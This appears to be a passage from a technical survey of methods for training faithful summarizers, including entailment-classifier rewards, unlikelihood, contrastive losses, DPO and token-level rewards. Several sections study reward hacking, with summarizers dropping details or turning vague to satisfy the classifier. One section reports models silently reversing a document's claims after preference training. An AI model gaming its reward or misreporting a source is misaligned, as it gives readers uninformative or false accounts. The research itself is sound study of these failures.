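The 95% intervals are calculated as if a model's 300 ratings were independent, although they cover only 100 summaries. The raters agreed completely on attribution for 60% of the examples. If they had always agreed, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the interval for the gain of 29.3 points would run from about 16 to 42, which is still a clear gain. For the version with $\alpha = 0.2$, the same calculation gives an interval from about −1 to 25 points, so its advantage over the supervised model is less certain.

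### Why the classifier accepted 95% and people 57%

Most of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The classifier accepted 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries and the raters accepted 27.3%, a difference of 36.6 points. After training with $\alpha = 0.1$, both measures had risen by about 30 points and the difference was 38.1 points. If the summarizer had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's errors, the classifier's score would have risen much more than the raters'.

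A better explanation is that the raters and the classifier apply different standards. The raters rejected a summary for a single unsupported detail. The classifier accepts anything with a probability above 0.5, and its definition of entailment includes inferences that are very likely but not certain.

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that a majority of raters still found unattributable, using the phrases the raters had marked. Twenty-eight had a local addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. Five others contradicted the article, and another five contained a major invention. The classifier had accepted most of the local additions.

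In one of these, the article mentions Kevin O'Malley without his job, and the summary calls him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues regard the title as true and suspect that the classifier also drew on what it had learned in pretraining. A large classifier can therefore accept a fact that isn't in the article because it learned that fact in pretraining, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the article reports. It may also accept additions that merely resemble what it learned.

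The classifier seems to miss most of the remaining errors, so more training on the same reward could remove few of them. It rejected 36.1% of the supervised model's summaries, while the raters rejected 72.7%, so it caught at most half of the unfaithful ones. After training, it rejected 5.3% and the raters 43.4%, so it caught at most one in eight. These comparisons are approximate because the classifier's figures cover the whole test set and the raters' only 100 articles. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits what training can achieve, and they expect better classifiers to raise that limit.

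### What the summarizer learned to change

To see how summaries became acceptable, Roit and colleagues followed 200 validation articles through training with $\alpha = 0.2$ and saved a summary every 4,000 steps. They inspected 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict had changed from one saved summary to the next, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. Some summaries changed in more than one way:

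| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Omitted a detail, such as a time, place or cause | 27 |
| Changed the main claim | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced a person, place or other participant | 8 |

One of the broader descriptions says that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The example of an omission drops the reason for two arrests after a boy's death at a water park, which was originally "on suspicion of manslaughter". The new version also changes the boy's age from three to four, and that change alone could explain the new verdict. At least one of the ages must be wrong, so the example mixes an omission with a correction.

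Up to two thirds of the inspected changes made a summary less specific. The smallest model, a T5 with 220 million parameters, lost much more detail under the same settings. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the references while its entailment score kept rising. Summaries from the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters stayed nearly the same length. Roit and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: larger summarizers can satisfy both parts of the reward at once, and a larger anchor gives a lower probability to summaries that have lost their content.

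The collapse was avoidable, since another run of the small model produced outputs averaging 17.7 tokens. The small RLEF model that people rated produced outputs they judged attributable 38.3% of the time, about the same as the 11-billion-parameter model with $\alpha = 0.2$. But finding good settings can take a lot of compute. The search for the largest model took 24 runs of about 17 hours each on 64 chips.

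Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried a larger anchor. They trained a small T5 on XSum with the same kind of entailment reward, but used the penalty to keep it close to a supervised model twelve times its size. The small model scored higher on ROUGE-2 than in their rerun of RLEF, where it was its own anchor, and the classifier rated its summaries as more consistent than the large model's. These results fit the explanation above, but Agarwal and colleagues also changed how they measured distance from the anchor, and their evidence for consistency comes from a classifier. The two papers share several authors, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

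RLEF gains less on other datasets. On Reddit posts with short summaries, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's output, and RLEF raised this to 99.4% with almost no change in ROUGE. Roit and colleagues also scored the published summaries of an earlier model trained on a reward from human preferences. The classifier accepted 94.6% of these, and they averaged 37 tokens, compared with 27 for RLEF. When the Reddit models were applied to CNN/DailyMail articles, RLEF raised entailment from 92.5% to 95.0%. Roit and colleagues report no human ratings for either dataset. The large gain on XSum therefore depends partly on how many errors models learn from XSum.

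### What one verdict per summary leaves unmeasured

Some of the gain in human ratings could come from shorter summaries. For a rough estimate, suppose every token has the same independent chance of introducing something unsupported. For the supervised model, with 27.3% of summaries attributable at 21.7 tokens, that chance is 5.8% per token. If the summaries shrank to 17.7 tokens and nothing else changed, 34.6% would be attributable. Length would then explain about 7 of the 29 points, and the chance per token would have to fall to 3.2% to explain the rest.

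Training shortens summaries by removing the details most likely to be wrong, which lowers the error rate per token without making the model better at getting details right. Roit and colleagues report neither a comparison with a supervised model limited to 18 tokens nor a count of the correct details in each summary, both of which would have been useful.

The ratings for main idea and conciseness both improved considerably, which rules out summaries that miss the point. But a summary could leave out a useful secondary fact without lowering either rating. The raters judged whether a main idea was present, and they marked a summary as less concise if it contained anything beyond the key information. On three of the four questions, leaving out a detail could therefore raise a summary's rating but not lower it, as long as the summary kept the main idea.

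Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) give examples of such summaries in *Conditioned Language Policy*. They trained one T5 model on different mixtures of rewards, so that a user can choose the balance after training. One XSum article is about a disc jockey named Cash who has been broadcasting for 50 years and who met Kenny Everett during his career. When ROUGE had most of the weight, the model called him Kenny Cash and placed his first show on Radio London, though according to the article his first broadcast was in Canada. When entailment had most of the weight, the model wrote, "A radio DJ has marked the 50th anniversary of his first broadcast." It also summarized an article full of viewing figures as "The Super Bowl has attracted a huge audience."

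Both sentences are faithful, and either could pass all four questions that Roit's raters answered, but they would poorly serve a reader who wanted to know which DJ or how many viewers. Another version of the model behaved differently, keeping the wrong name even with most of the weight on entailment. Wang and colleagues note that their entailment reward favours concise summaries, and in the experiments with a single combined reward they gave ROUGE a weight of 0.1 to discourage reward hacking. They used a language model rather than people to compare the results.

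More recent evaluations measure faithfulness and content separately. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a summarizer with reinforcement learning on scientific papers and chat histories. GPT-4.1 compares two summaries twice, first on which stays closer to the observed text and then on which keeps more of the information needed for later questions or replies. A vague summary can be judged more faithful even though it leaves out more of that information.

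### All-or-nothing rewards for longer answers

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give each answer a single reward, even though it contains dozens of claims. Their generator, Qwen3, answers questions from memory. A larger Qwen model compares the complete answer with passages from the web and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The generator never sees the passages, so the reward concerns truth according to the web, not faithfulness to a text in the prompt. Statements that the passages neither support nor contradict do not lower the reward. This makes sense when a search may have missed the evidence, but not for a summarizer, whose source is complete.

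An all-or-nothing reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a one-in-ten chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims passes 4% of the time, while one with 14 claims passes 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues saw the model produce overly short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was weak, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

They also counted the claims, which was not done in the XSum experiments. In biographies written by the 8-billion-parameter model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in wrong claims. For comparison, they trained the same model to increase the proportion of claims that the passages supported. Averaged over two sets of long answers, this reward lowered the rate of wrong claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, almost as far as the single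 verdict did (37.5%). But it also lowered the win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the single verdict left it at 53.9%. Language models made all of these judgments, and the claim counts give minor correct facts the same weight as central ones.

Another way to protect content is to reward usefulness only when the output is also faithful. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) does this for an agent that looks up medical evidence before it answers. An entailment classifier compares each claim with the evidence cited for it, and a correct answer earns its reward only if it meets the faithfulness condition. A weighted sum of correctness and faithfulness would still give part of the reward to a correct answer with invented support or a well-supported answer to the wrong question.

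Some tasks may not need an entailment reward. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a model summarizes online content so that it can be checked against a moderation policy, and the reward is 1 if the resulting decision is correct. The paper also describes an optional reward for faithful summaries but sets its weight to zero, because correct decisions and a KL penalty were enough to keep the summaries faithful. This is plausible where an invented detail tends to cause a wrong decision. But the reward would not penalize an invented detail that doesn't affect a decision, and news summaries contain many details that no decision depends on.

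## Learning from pairs of better and worse supported outputs

Training on comparisons requires only two texts for the same source and a label for the better one, whereas training with a reward requires a score for every output and can go wrong if the scores are badly scaled.

### Lowering the probability of contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a chatbot to give contradictory replies a low probability. For a bad output $y^-$, the unlikelihood loss is

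$$L_{\text{UL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid y^-_{<t}, x)\big)$$

This loss grows as the tokens of the bad output become more probable. The full objective is ordinary cross-entropy on good replies plus a weighted version of this loss.

The labels come from entailment data, without a classifier. Dialogue NLI contains pairs of sentences from conversations in which people played assigned characters. Crowdworkers marked which fact each sentence expresses, and the entailment labels follow from these marks. Li, Roller and colleagues used contradictions as bad replies, and entailed and neutral sentences as good ones. Counting neutral sentences as good makes sense in conversation, where a reply may add something new, but it would teach a summarizer that invented details are acceptable.

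Before this training, the model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradiction in only 18% of test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 78%. With a whole conversation as context, the share rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability, rose from 12.5 to 248.9 on contradictions but only from 11.4 to 11.9 on ordinary conversation.

All of these tests use ready-made sentences. Li, Roller and colleagues had people compare models trained with other versions of the loss, which target repetition and overused words, but nobody counted contradictions in the chatbot's own replies.

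The loss also penalizes every token of a bad output, including the harmless ones. Suppose the decoder gives "canada" a probability of 0.50 at the start of the fencing headline, and gives "'s" a probability of 0.99 after "women". The wrong country adds −ln(1 − 0.50), or 0.69, to the loss, while the harmless "'s" adds −ln(1 − 0.99), or 4.61. Cross-entropy on good headlines raises the probability of "'s", so the two terms conflict on ordinary English.

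### Contrasting references with corrupted summaries

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, compare the model's internal vectors for good and bad summaries. Each article has two good summaries, the reference and a copy that a program translated into German and back. The bad summaries contain errors. For two good summaries $i$ and $j$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

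where $k$ runs over all the other summaries of the article, good and bad. The vector $h$ is the average of the decoder's last-layer outputs over the summary's tokens, passed through a small extra network. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is 1. If the good summaries have a similarity of 0.95 and a single bad one has a similarity of 0.90 to the first, the loss is 0.67. Lowering the second similarity to 0 reduces the loss to 0.33.

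This formula does not include the probability of the bad summary, but pushing the vectors apart can still change the generated text because the decoder computes its next-word probabilities from the same last-layer outputs. Cao and Wang add the contrastive loss to cross-entropy with equal weight.

The labels come from heuristics. One method replaces a name in the reference with another name of the same type from the article, so an owl found in Flintshire becomes one found in Bettisfield. Other methods use BART to fill in a deleted name or phrase, or use a summarizer to rewrite everything from the name onwards. The most successful method on XSum uses the summarizer's own output. In one summary, BART named the wrong opponent for a football match, "Manchester City", and gave the first token of that name a probability of only 0.10. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct first name that the article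 also lacks. Cao and Wang therefore treated a summary as bad if the first token of any name or number had a probability below a threshold, which they chose using human annotations.

The other half of the heuristic is weaker because it treats every reference as good. Most XSum references contain something the article does not support, so the loss often contrasts one unfaithful summary with another.

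Three judges compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with summaries from a BART model trained only on cross-entropy. The table gives the percentage of judgments in which they found the new summary more factually consistent and the percentage in which they found it less consistent. The rest were ties.

| Training | XSum, better | XSum, worse | CNN/DailyMail, better | CNN/DailyMail, worse |
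|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, names filled in by BART | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| Contrastive, summaries of other articles | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence summaries | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

On CNN/DailyMail, summaries of unrelated articles worked as well as summaries with realistic errors, so the gain did not come from teaching the model about its own mistakes. On XSum, the realistic errors did help. We can't tell from the judges' verdicts whether the contrastive loss is better than unlikelihood, because the two models were trained on different bad summaries.

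With the same bad summaries, the contrastive loss did better than unlikelihood in 12 of 14 comparisons on QuestEval, a question-based metric similar to Q2. The differences were small, and even the gain over cross-entropy on XSum was only from 33.09 to 33.35. Unlikelihood sometimes greatly reduced ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference, allowing gaps. With low-confidence summaries as the bad examples, it lowered ROUGE-L on XSum from 37.1 to 32.0, while the contrastive loss lowered it to 36.2. One would expect this if unlikelihood also suppresses harmless words.

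### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss, DPO, that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or policy gradient. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, starts from the ideal result of training on a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

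Here $p_0$ is the frozen anchor model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal end point of Roit and colleagues' method is a special case, with $r = \log e(x,y)$ and $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible outputs, but it is the same for any two outputs with the same source. A common model of preferences sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In this difference $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$ and maximizing the probability of the observed preferences gives the loss:

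$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO formula does not refer to entailment, so people, a classifier or a simple rule can decide which output is better. This choice determines what the model learns. DPO does not rule out reward hacking. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports a slight drop in performance in one experiment and leaves open whether over-optimization caused it.

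### Near-identical summaries and two imperfect metrics

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses DPO to make summarizers more faithful. The method needs only source documents, not reference summaries or human labels.

The model first writes two summaries of each document. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial summaries at each step and ends with a ranked list. Ye and colleagues paired the first summary on this list with either the second summary or the greedy output. The paired summaries usually differ in only a few words.

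Two metrics then score both summaries. SummaC-Conv uses an entailment classifier to compare every summary sentence with every source sentence, and a small trained layer combines the results into one score. SBERTScore represents each sentence as a vector, finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, and averages these similarities. The metrics use different scales, so Ye and colleagues used only the ranking from each metric and dropped a pair if the two rankings disagreed.

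Here is how the filter would treat two pairs of fencing headlines, with invented scores:

| Pair | Headline | SummaC-Conv | SBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | france wins women 's epee team event | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| A | canada wins women 's epee team event | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| B | france beats china for epee gold | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | china beats france for epee gold | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Both metrics rank the French headline first in pair A, so the filter keeps the pair and uses that headline as $y_w$. In pair B the two headlines contain the same words, and the similarity metric gives the wrong one a slightly higher score. The filter drops this pair even though the entailment metric ranks the headlines correctly.

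For pair A, suppose the anchor gives the French headline a probability of 0.02 and the Canadian one 0.10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the model and the anchor are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the French headline to 0.04 and lowers the Canadian one to 0.05, the log ratios are +0.693 and −0.693. Multiplying their difference, 1.386, by $\beta$ gives 0.139, so the loss falls to −ln σ(0.139), or 0.626.

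The gradient of the loss shows why similar pairs are useful:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma)\,\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the correct ranking. Both headlines continue with "wins women 's epee team event", so the terms for these words largely cancel, and most of the update goes to "france" and "canada". Unlikelihood would have penalized all seven words of the Canadian headline.

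DPO has a weakness of its own, because only the difference between the log ratios matters. If the French headline fell to 0.01 and the Canadian one to 0.0125, the loss would also be 0.626, although the correct headline had become less probable. (The formula that Ye and colleagues print lacks the anchor and the minus sign. This is probably a slip, since they describe the method as standard DPO.)

### Results for four models

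Ye and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs for each model on each dataset. The filter removed 27% to 37% of them, leaving about 714 for BART on XSum. The second dataset, TL;DR, consists of Reddit posts with short summaries. The team tested the trained models with AlignScore, which uses a classifier to compare chunks of the summary with chunks of the source.

| Model | XSum, before | XSum, after | TL;DR, before | TL;DR, human preferences | TL;DR, after |
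|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 |

BART gained 24.7 points on XSum and 9.3 on TL;DR, while the two newest models, LLaMA and DeepSeek, gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points. BART and GPT-J had first trained on the datasets' references, whereas LLaMA and DeepSeek received only an instruction to summarize. Much of BART's gain on XSum may therefore come from reversing the effect of training on unfaithful references.

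Training worked much better when the metrics chose the better summary in each pair. Model-based preference optimization instead always labels the beam search output as better, without scoring either summary. On BART's near-identical XSum pairs, it reached an AlignScore of 62.0, compared with 86.6 using the metrics' labels. When the second summary was the greedy output, the scores were 36.3 and 86.1. Pairing similar summaries also helped. When the second summary was randomly sampled, the metrics' labels brought BART only to 72.0.

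Training on general human preferences from TL;DR pairs lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. Annotators had judged the pairs on overall quality, not faithfulness in particular. But this baseline used reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, so both the training method and the labels differ in the comparison.

No people judged the summaries in this study. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv both apply a classifier to small pieces of text, so they may share mistakes, and a model trained on one could score higher on the other without becoming more faithful. Ye and colleagues also report that BART's score on FactCC, another entailment classifier, rose from 65.7 to 83.3 on XSum. This adds little evidence of faithfulness, since Cao and Wang found almost no correlation (−0.02) on XSum between FactCC scores and the share of words that human annotators marked as wrong. FactCC and AlignScore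 also disagree in some cases. Always preferring the beam search output raised GPT-J's FactCC score on XSum by 11.4 points but lowered its AlignScore by 6.2.

ChatGPT sorted the remaining errors by type. Errors in nouns (such as names and dates), in relations between people or events, and in quantities mostly became less common, and more summaries had no errors at all. Ye and colleagues do not claim a similar drop in the broader categories of intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

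ChatGPT also compared the overall quality of summaries of 500 documents per dataset. It preferred the summaries generated before the training in seven of eight cases, and chose the new TL;DR summaries over those generated after training on human preferences only 39% to 43% of the time. Its usual reason was that the other summary had more detail. The new summaries left out details that might have been wrong, much like summaries generated after training on an entailment reward.

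### When agreement between metrics helps

Suppose two metrics each rank 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. They disagree on the other 32%, which the filter removes. Of the remaining pairs, 64 out of 68 have the correct label, so label accuracy rises from 80% to 94%.

If the metrics always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 80%. If they share only some mistakes, and both are wrong on 10% of pairs, they disagree on 20% and the remaining labels are 87.5% accurate. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a label is correct only if one metric is usually right when the other is wrong.

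The share of pairs removed, 28.6% for BART on XSum, doesn't show which case applies. Two metrics that are each 83% accurate and make independent mistakes would disagree about that often, and 96% of the remaining labels would be correct. But two metrics that are each 75% accurate and share some of their mistakes could disagree just as often, and then only 85% would be correct. To tell these cases apart, people would have to label a sample of the pairs, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

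There are reasons to expect both kinds of mistakes. Similarity between sentence vectors is a poor way to tell whether a summary has swapped the winner and loser, an error that an entailment classifier can often detect. But both metrics compare the summary with one source sentence at a time, so both may rank a summary that correctly combines facts from two sentences below one that copies a single sentence. The filter would then keep the wrong label.

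Without the filter, pairs on which the metrics disagree can enter training with opposite labels, but the filter's measured benefit is uneven. Ye and colleagues trained models with and without it in 16 settings, and AlignScore was higher with it in 11. The filter added 6 to 8 points for BART on XSum and 5.8 in one GPT-J setting. In the other 13 settings, the difference was less than 2 points in either direction. On TL;DR, when both summaries in each pair came from beam search, GPT-J scored higher with SummaC-Conv alone (95.3) than with both metrics and the filter (93.7).

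### Preference training for other goals

Companies also use preference training to make language models helpful and harmless, and this can make the models less faithful to some sources. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of documents. Each pair contains two versions of an invented report on a large research project. The reports average 264 words, and the two versions differ only in their central claim. For example, one version concludes that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, and the other that COVID-19 vaccines alter it permanently. The first version agrees with what models usually learn in training, and the second conflicts with it.

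The models had to summarize each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if the model added a separate note that the claim was false. The researchers subtracted the percentage of faithful summaries for conflicting claims from the percentage for agreeing ones. A language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and its labels matched the majority label on all 100 outputs that five people also labeled.

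All 22 models and training stages tested had a gap of between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. For four models, the developers had released versions after supervised training, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

| Model | Gap after supervised training | Gap after DPO | Gap after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
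| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap grew most during DPO in all four. Faithfulness to agreeing claims hardly changed, so a test on ordinary news might not have revealed the problem. On conflicting claims about health, science and social groups, the share of faithful summaries from Tulu-3 70B fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The model reversed the document's claim without notice in 46.9% of cases, up from 6.2% before DPO.

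The invented reports probably exaggerate this error. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models summarize 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but the models mostly weakened the claim and almost never reversed it.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data label a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse output, but their evidence is mixed. When they scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers with the reward model released by Tulu-3's developers, the faithful answer scored higher in 78.6% of pairs on the health, science and social topics, and in 97.4% on matters of opinion. The unfaithful answer scored higher in most pairs only for plain factual falsehoods, such as the sun orbiting the earth. They also retrained an 8-billion-parameter model without safety-related examples. After DPO, the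 gap on the health, science and social topics was 32.9 points instead of 40.4, so about four fifths of it remained. They acknowledge that another algorithm might have learned the same behaviour from the same data.

In a final experiment, Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 new pairs in which the better output was a faithful summary of a conflicting claim. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same test conditions. The share of faithful summaries of conflicting claims rose from 74.1% to 86.7%. But the supervised model that both runs started from had already reached 88.4%, so the new pairs avoided most of the harm without making the model more faithful than it was before DPO. They did not test whether the retrained model was still as safe and capable as the original.

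## Training signals for single words, claims and reasoning steps

Near-identical preference pairs work well because most of the update falls on the few words that differ. A reward for a whole output affects every word. In the headline "france wins epee gold in paris", the fencing source supports the win but not the city. Suppose a classifier gives this headline 0.10 and the model's other samples average 0.60. The difference, −0.50, multiplies the gradient for every word, so training lowers the probability of "france" and "gold" along with "paris". If the other samples averaged below 0.10, training would raise the probability of "paris" along with "france". One score for a whole output does not show which words were responsible for it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

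Roit and colleagues' single reward at the last token has the same weakness. Their learned baseline protects words that come after an error but not the correct words before it, because the baseline's prediction drops only once the error has appeared.

Over many samples these mistakes cancel out, because headlines that begin with "france" and name no city score well and raise the probability of "france" again. The credit problem is therefore mainly noise, which matters because training usually draws only a few samples per source.

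Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *BALTO* that when the language model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions from supplied documents, an average of 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were unsupported. Yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error. At that average rate, a 300-token answer would have about eight unsupported tokens, and a penalty on the whole answer would also apply to the other 292.

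*TIAO* (2026) describes the same mismatch in summarization and concentrates the updates on tokens that depend on the source. But a token can depend on the source without being supported by it. For example, a model that writes "china beats france" takes both names from the source but gets the result wrong.

### Entailment for one grammatical relation at a time

A classifier has to judge units smaller than a sentence to find which words are wrong. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) uses the dependency arc, a link that a grammatical parser draws between a word and another word that depends on it. In the headline above, arcs link "wins" to its subject "france", to its object "gold", and to "paris". The source entails an arc if it entails the relation that the arc expresses between the two words. The source entails all of these arcs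 except the one to "paris". In "china beats france", it entails neither of the two main arcs, although both names appear in the source.

Goyal and Durrett use only two labels, so neutral and contradictory relations both count as errors. They also assume that the output describes the same events as the source unless there is direct evidence otherwise. For example, two sentences about a championship are taken to concern the same one.

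A pretrained encoder, ELECTRA, reads the source and the output together. For an arc $a$, the classifier joins the vectors for the head word, the dependent word and the grammatical label, and converts the result into probabilities:

$$r_a = [\,h_{\text{head}};\; h_{\text{dependent}};\; h_{\text{label}}\,], \qquad p(\text{entailed} \mid a, x) = \text{softmax}(W r_a)_{\text{entailed}}$$

Labeling arcs by hand is slow and difficult, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from paraphrases. They treated every arc in a good paraphrase as entailed. For negative examples, they took the three lowest-ranked of ten model-generated paraphrases and marked an arc as not entailed if it did not appear in the input, the good paraphrase or the model's top-ranked paraphrase. On 100 hand-labeled sentence pairs, the automatic labels were right 82% of the time.

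Falke and colleagues collected 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. The arc classifier scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of the pairs, compared with 82.0% for ELECTRA trained on whole sentences from MultiNLI, a difference of only six pairs. The gap was larger when each model was trained on 42,000 examples from MultiNLI, with 78.5% for the arc classifier and 68.8% for ELECTRA.

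In these tests, a sentence's score was the average of the scores of all its arcs. Strictly, one failed arc should be enough to reject the sentence, but using the lowest score proved unstable. The arcs also don't mark negation or quantity, so the encoder has to identify these from context.

### Leaving unsupported words out of the loss

A classifier that locates errors can also clean up training data. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, applied theirs to the XSum references and left the unsupported words out of the cross-entropy loss:

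$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} M_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

Here $M_t$ is 0 if the classifier rejects the word and 1 otherwise. Kang and Hashimoto's method would drop a whole headline because it contains "Thursday", while this one drops only that word.

The classifier first needed better training data. Versions trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names or low-ranked paraphrases, scored between 50.9% and 54.2% on real XSum summaries, where guessing would score 50%. Goyal and Durrett then trained on 2,000 summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had highlighted the unsupported words. Accuracy rose to 78.7%, compared with 65.6% for a classifier that learned only whether each whole summary was faithful. On CNN/DailyMail the arc classifier reached 55.9%, so the benefit of training on these labels did not carry over to a different kind of summary.

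The resulting mask is rough because it drops every word in a failed arc. In "france wins epee gold in paris", it would drop "wins" as well as "paris". In a test, human annotators had marked 62.0% of the words the classifier rejected, and the classifier rejected 83.9% of all the words they had marked. Both figures are probably a little high because Goyal and Durrett used the same test data to choose this version of the classifier.

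A BART model already trained on XSum was trained further on 50,000 examples. Crowdworkers then judged summaries of 50 articles, with seven workers per summary.

| Training | Unsupported words, by classifier (%) | Sentences with an error, by classifier (%) | Judged factual by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32.2 | 74.0 | 37.4 |
| Dropping high-loss examples | 31.1 | 70.9 | 39.1 |
| Dropping unsupported words | 23.7 | 61.4 | 46.5 |

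The classifier that built the mask also produced the first two columns, so the human ratings matter more. They improved by 9.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 16 points if all 350 ratings per model were independent, or about −10 to 28 if the seven workers always agreed with each other. The improvement is therefore likely but not certain.

Masking stops training the model to write "Thursday" but doesn't penalize it for doing so. The word also stays in the context the model uses when learning to predict the next words. Masking therefore does little to stop a model that has already learned to add such details, which may be why the classifier still found errors in 61.4% of sentences.

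*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) trains against wrong words. It alters a summary, for example by changing "November" to "October", and trains the model to classify each token as correct or corrupted. The labels depend on the original summary, so an unsupported word already in it would count as correct. Artificial changes could also differ from a model's real errors, as they did on XSum.

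### Rewards for single claims

Recent work trains language models by reinforcement learning, scoring smaller units of their own outputs. Li, Guo and colleagues reward claims in the final answer. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also examines the final answer, while *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Both of these use the verifier HHEM-2.1, a small model that checks whether a passage supports a text.

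| Work | In place of the entailment classifier | Premise | Hypothesis | What the reward applies to | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | Supplied documents | One claim | Single tokens | Language models, answer keys |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained on human labels | Supplied documents | Whole answer | Whole answer | The same Qwen3-4B |
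| Li and Ng | HHEM-2.1 | Wikipedia passages | One reasoning sentence | Whole output, adjusted by sentence | Language models, answer keys |
| Nie and colleagues | HHEM-2.1 | Supplied passage | One reasoning sentence | Single sentences | Qwen3-32B, answer keys |

Li, Guo and colleagues have Qwen3.5 extract each checkable claim from an answer, compare it with the documents and pick out the tokens responsible for any error. If an answer has $N^-$ unsupported and $N^+$ supported tokens, the weight of token $t$ in the policy gradient is

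$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is unsupported} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the headline, "paris" would receive −1 and the four words "france wins epee gold" +0.25 each. The weights add up to zero, so training moves probability from unsupported to supported words without penalizing the headline as a whole. An answer with no errors receives no weights, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe claims.

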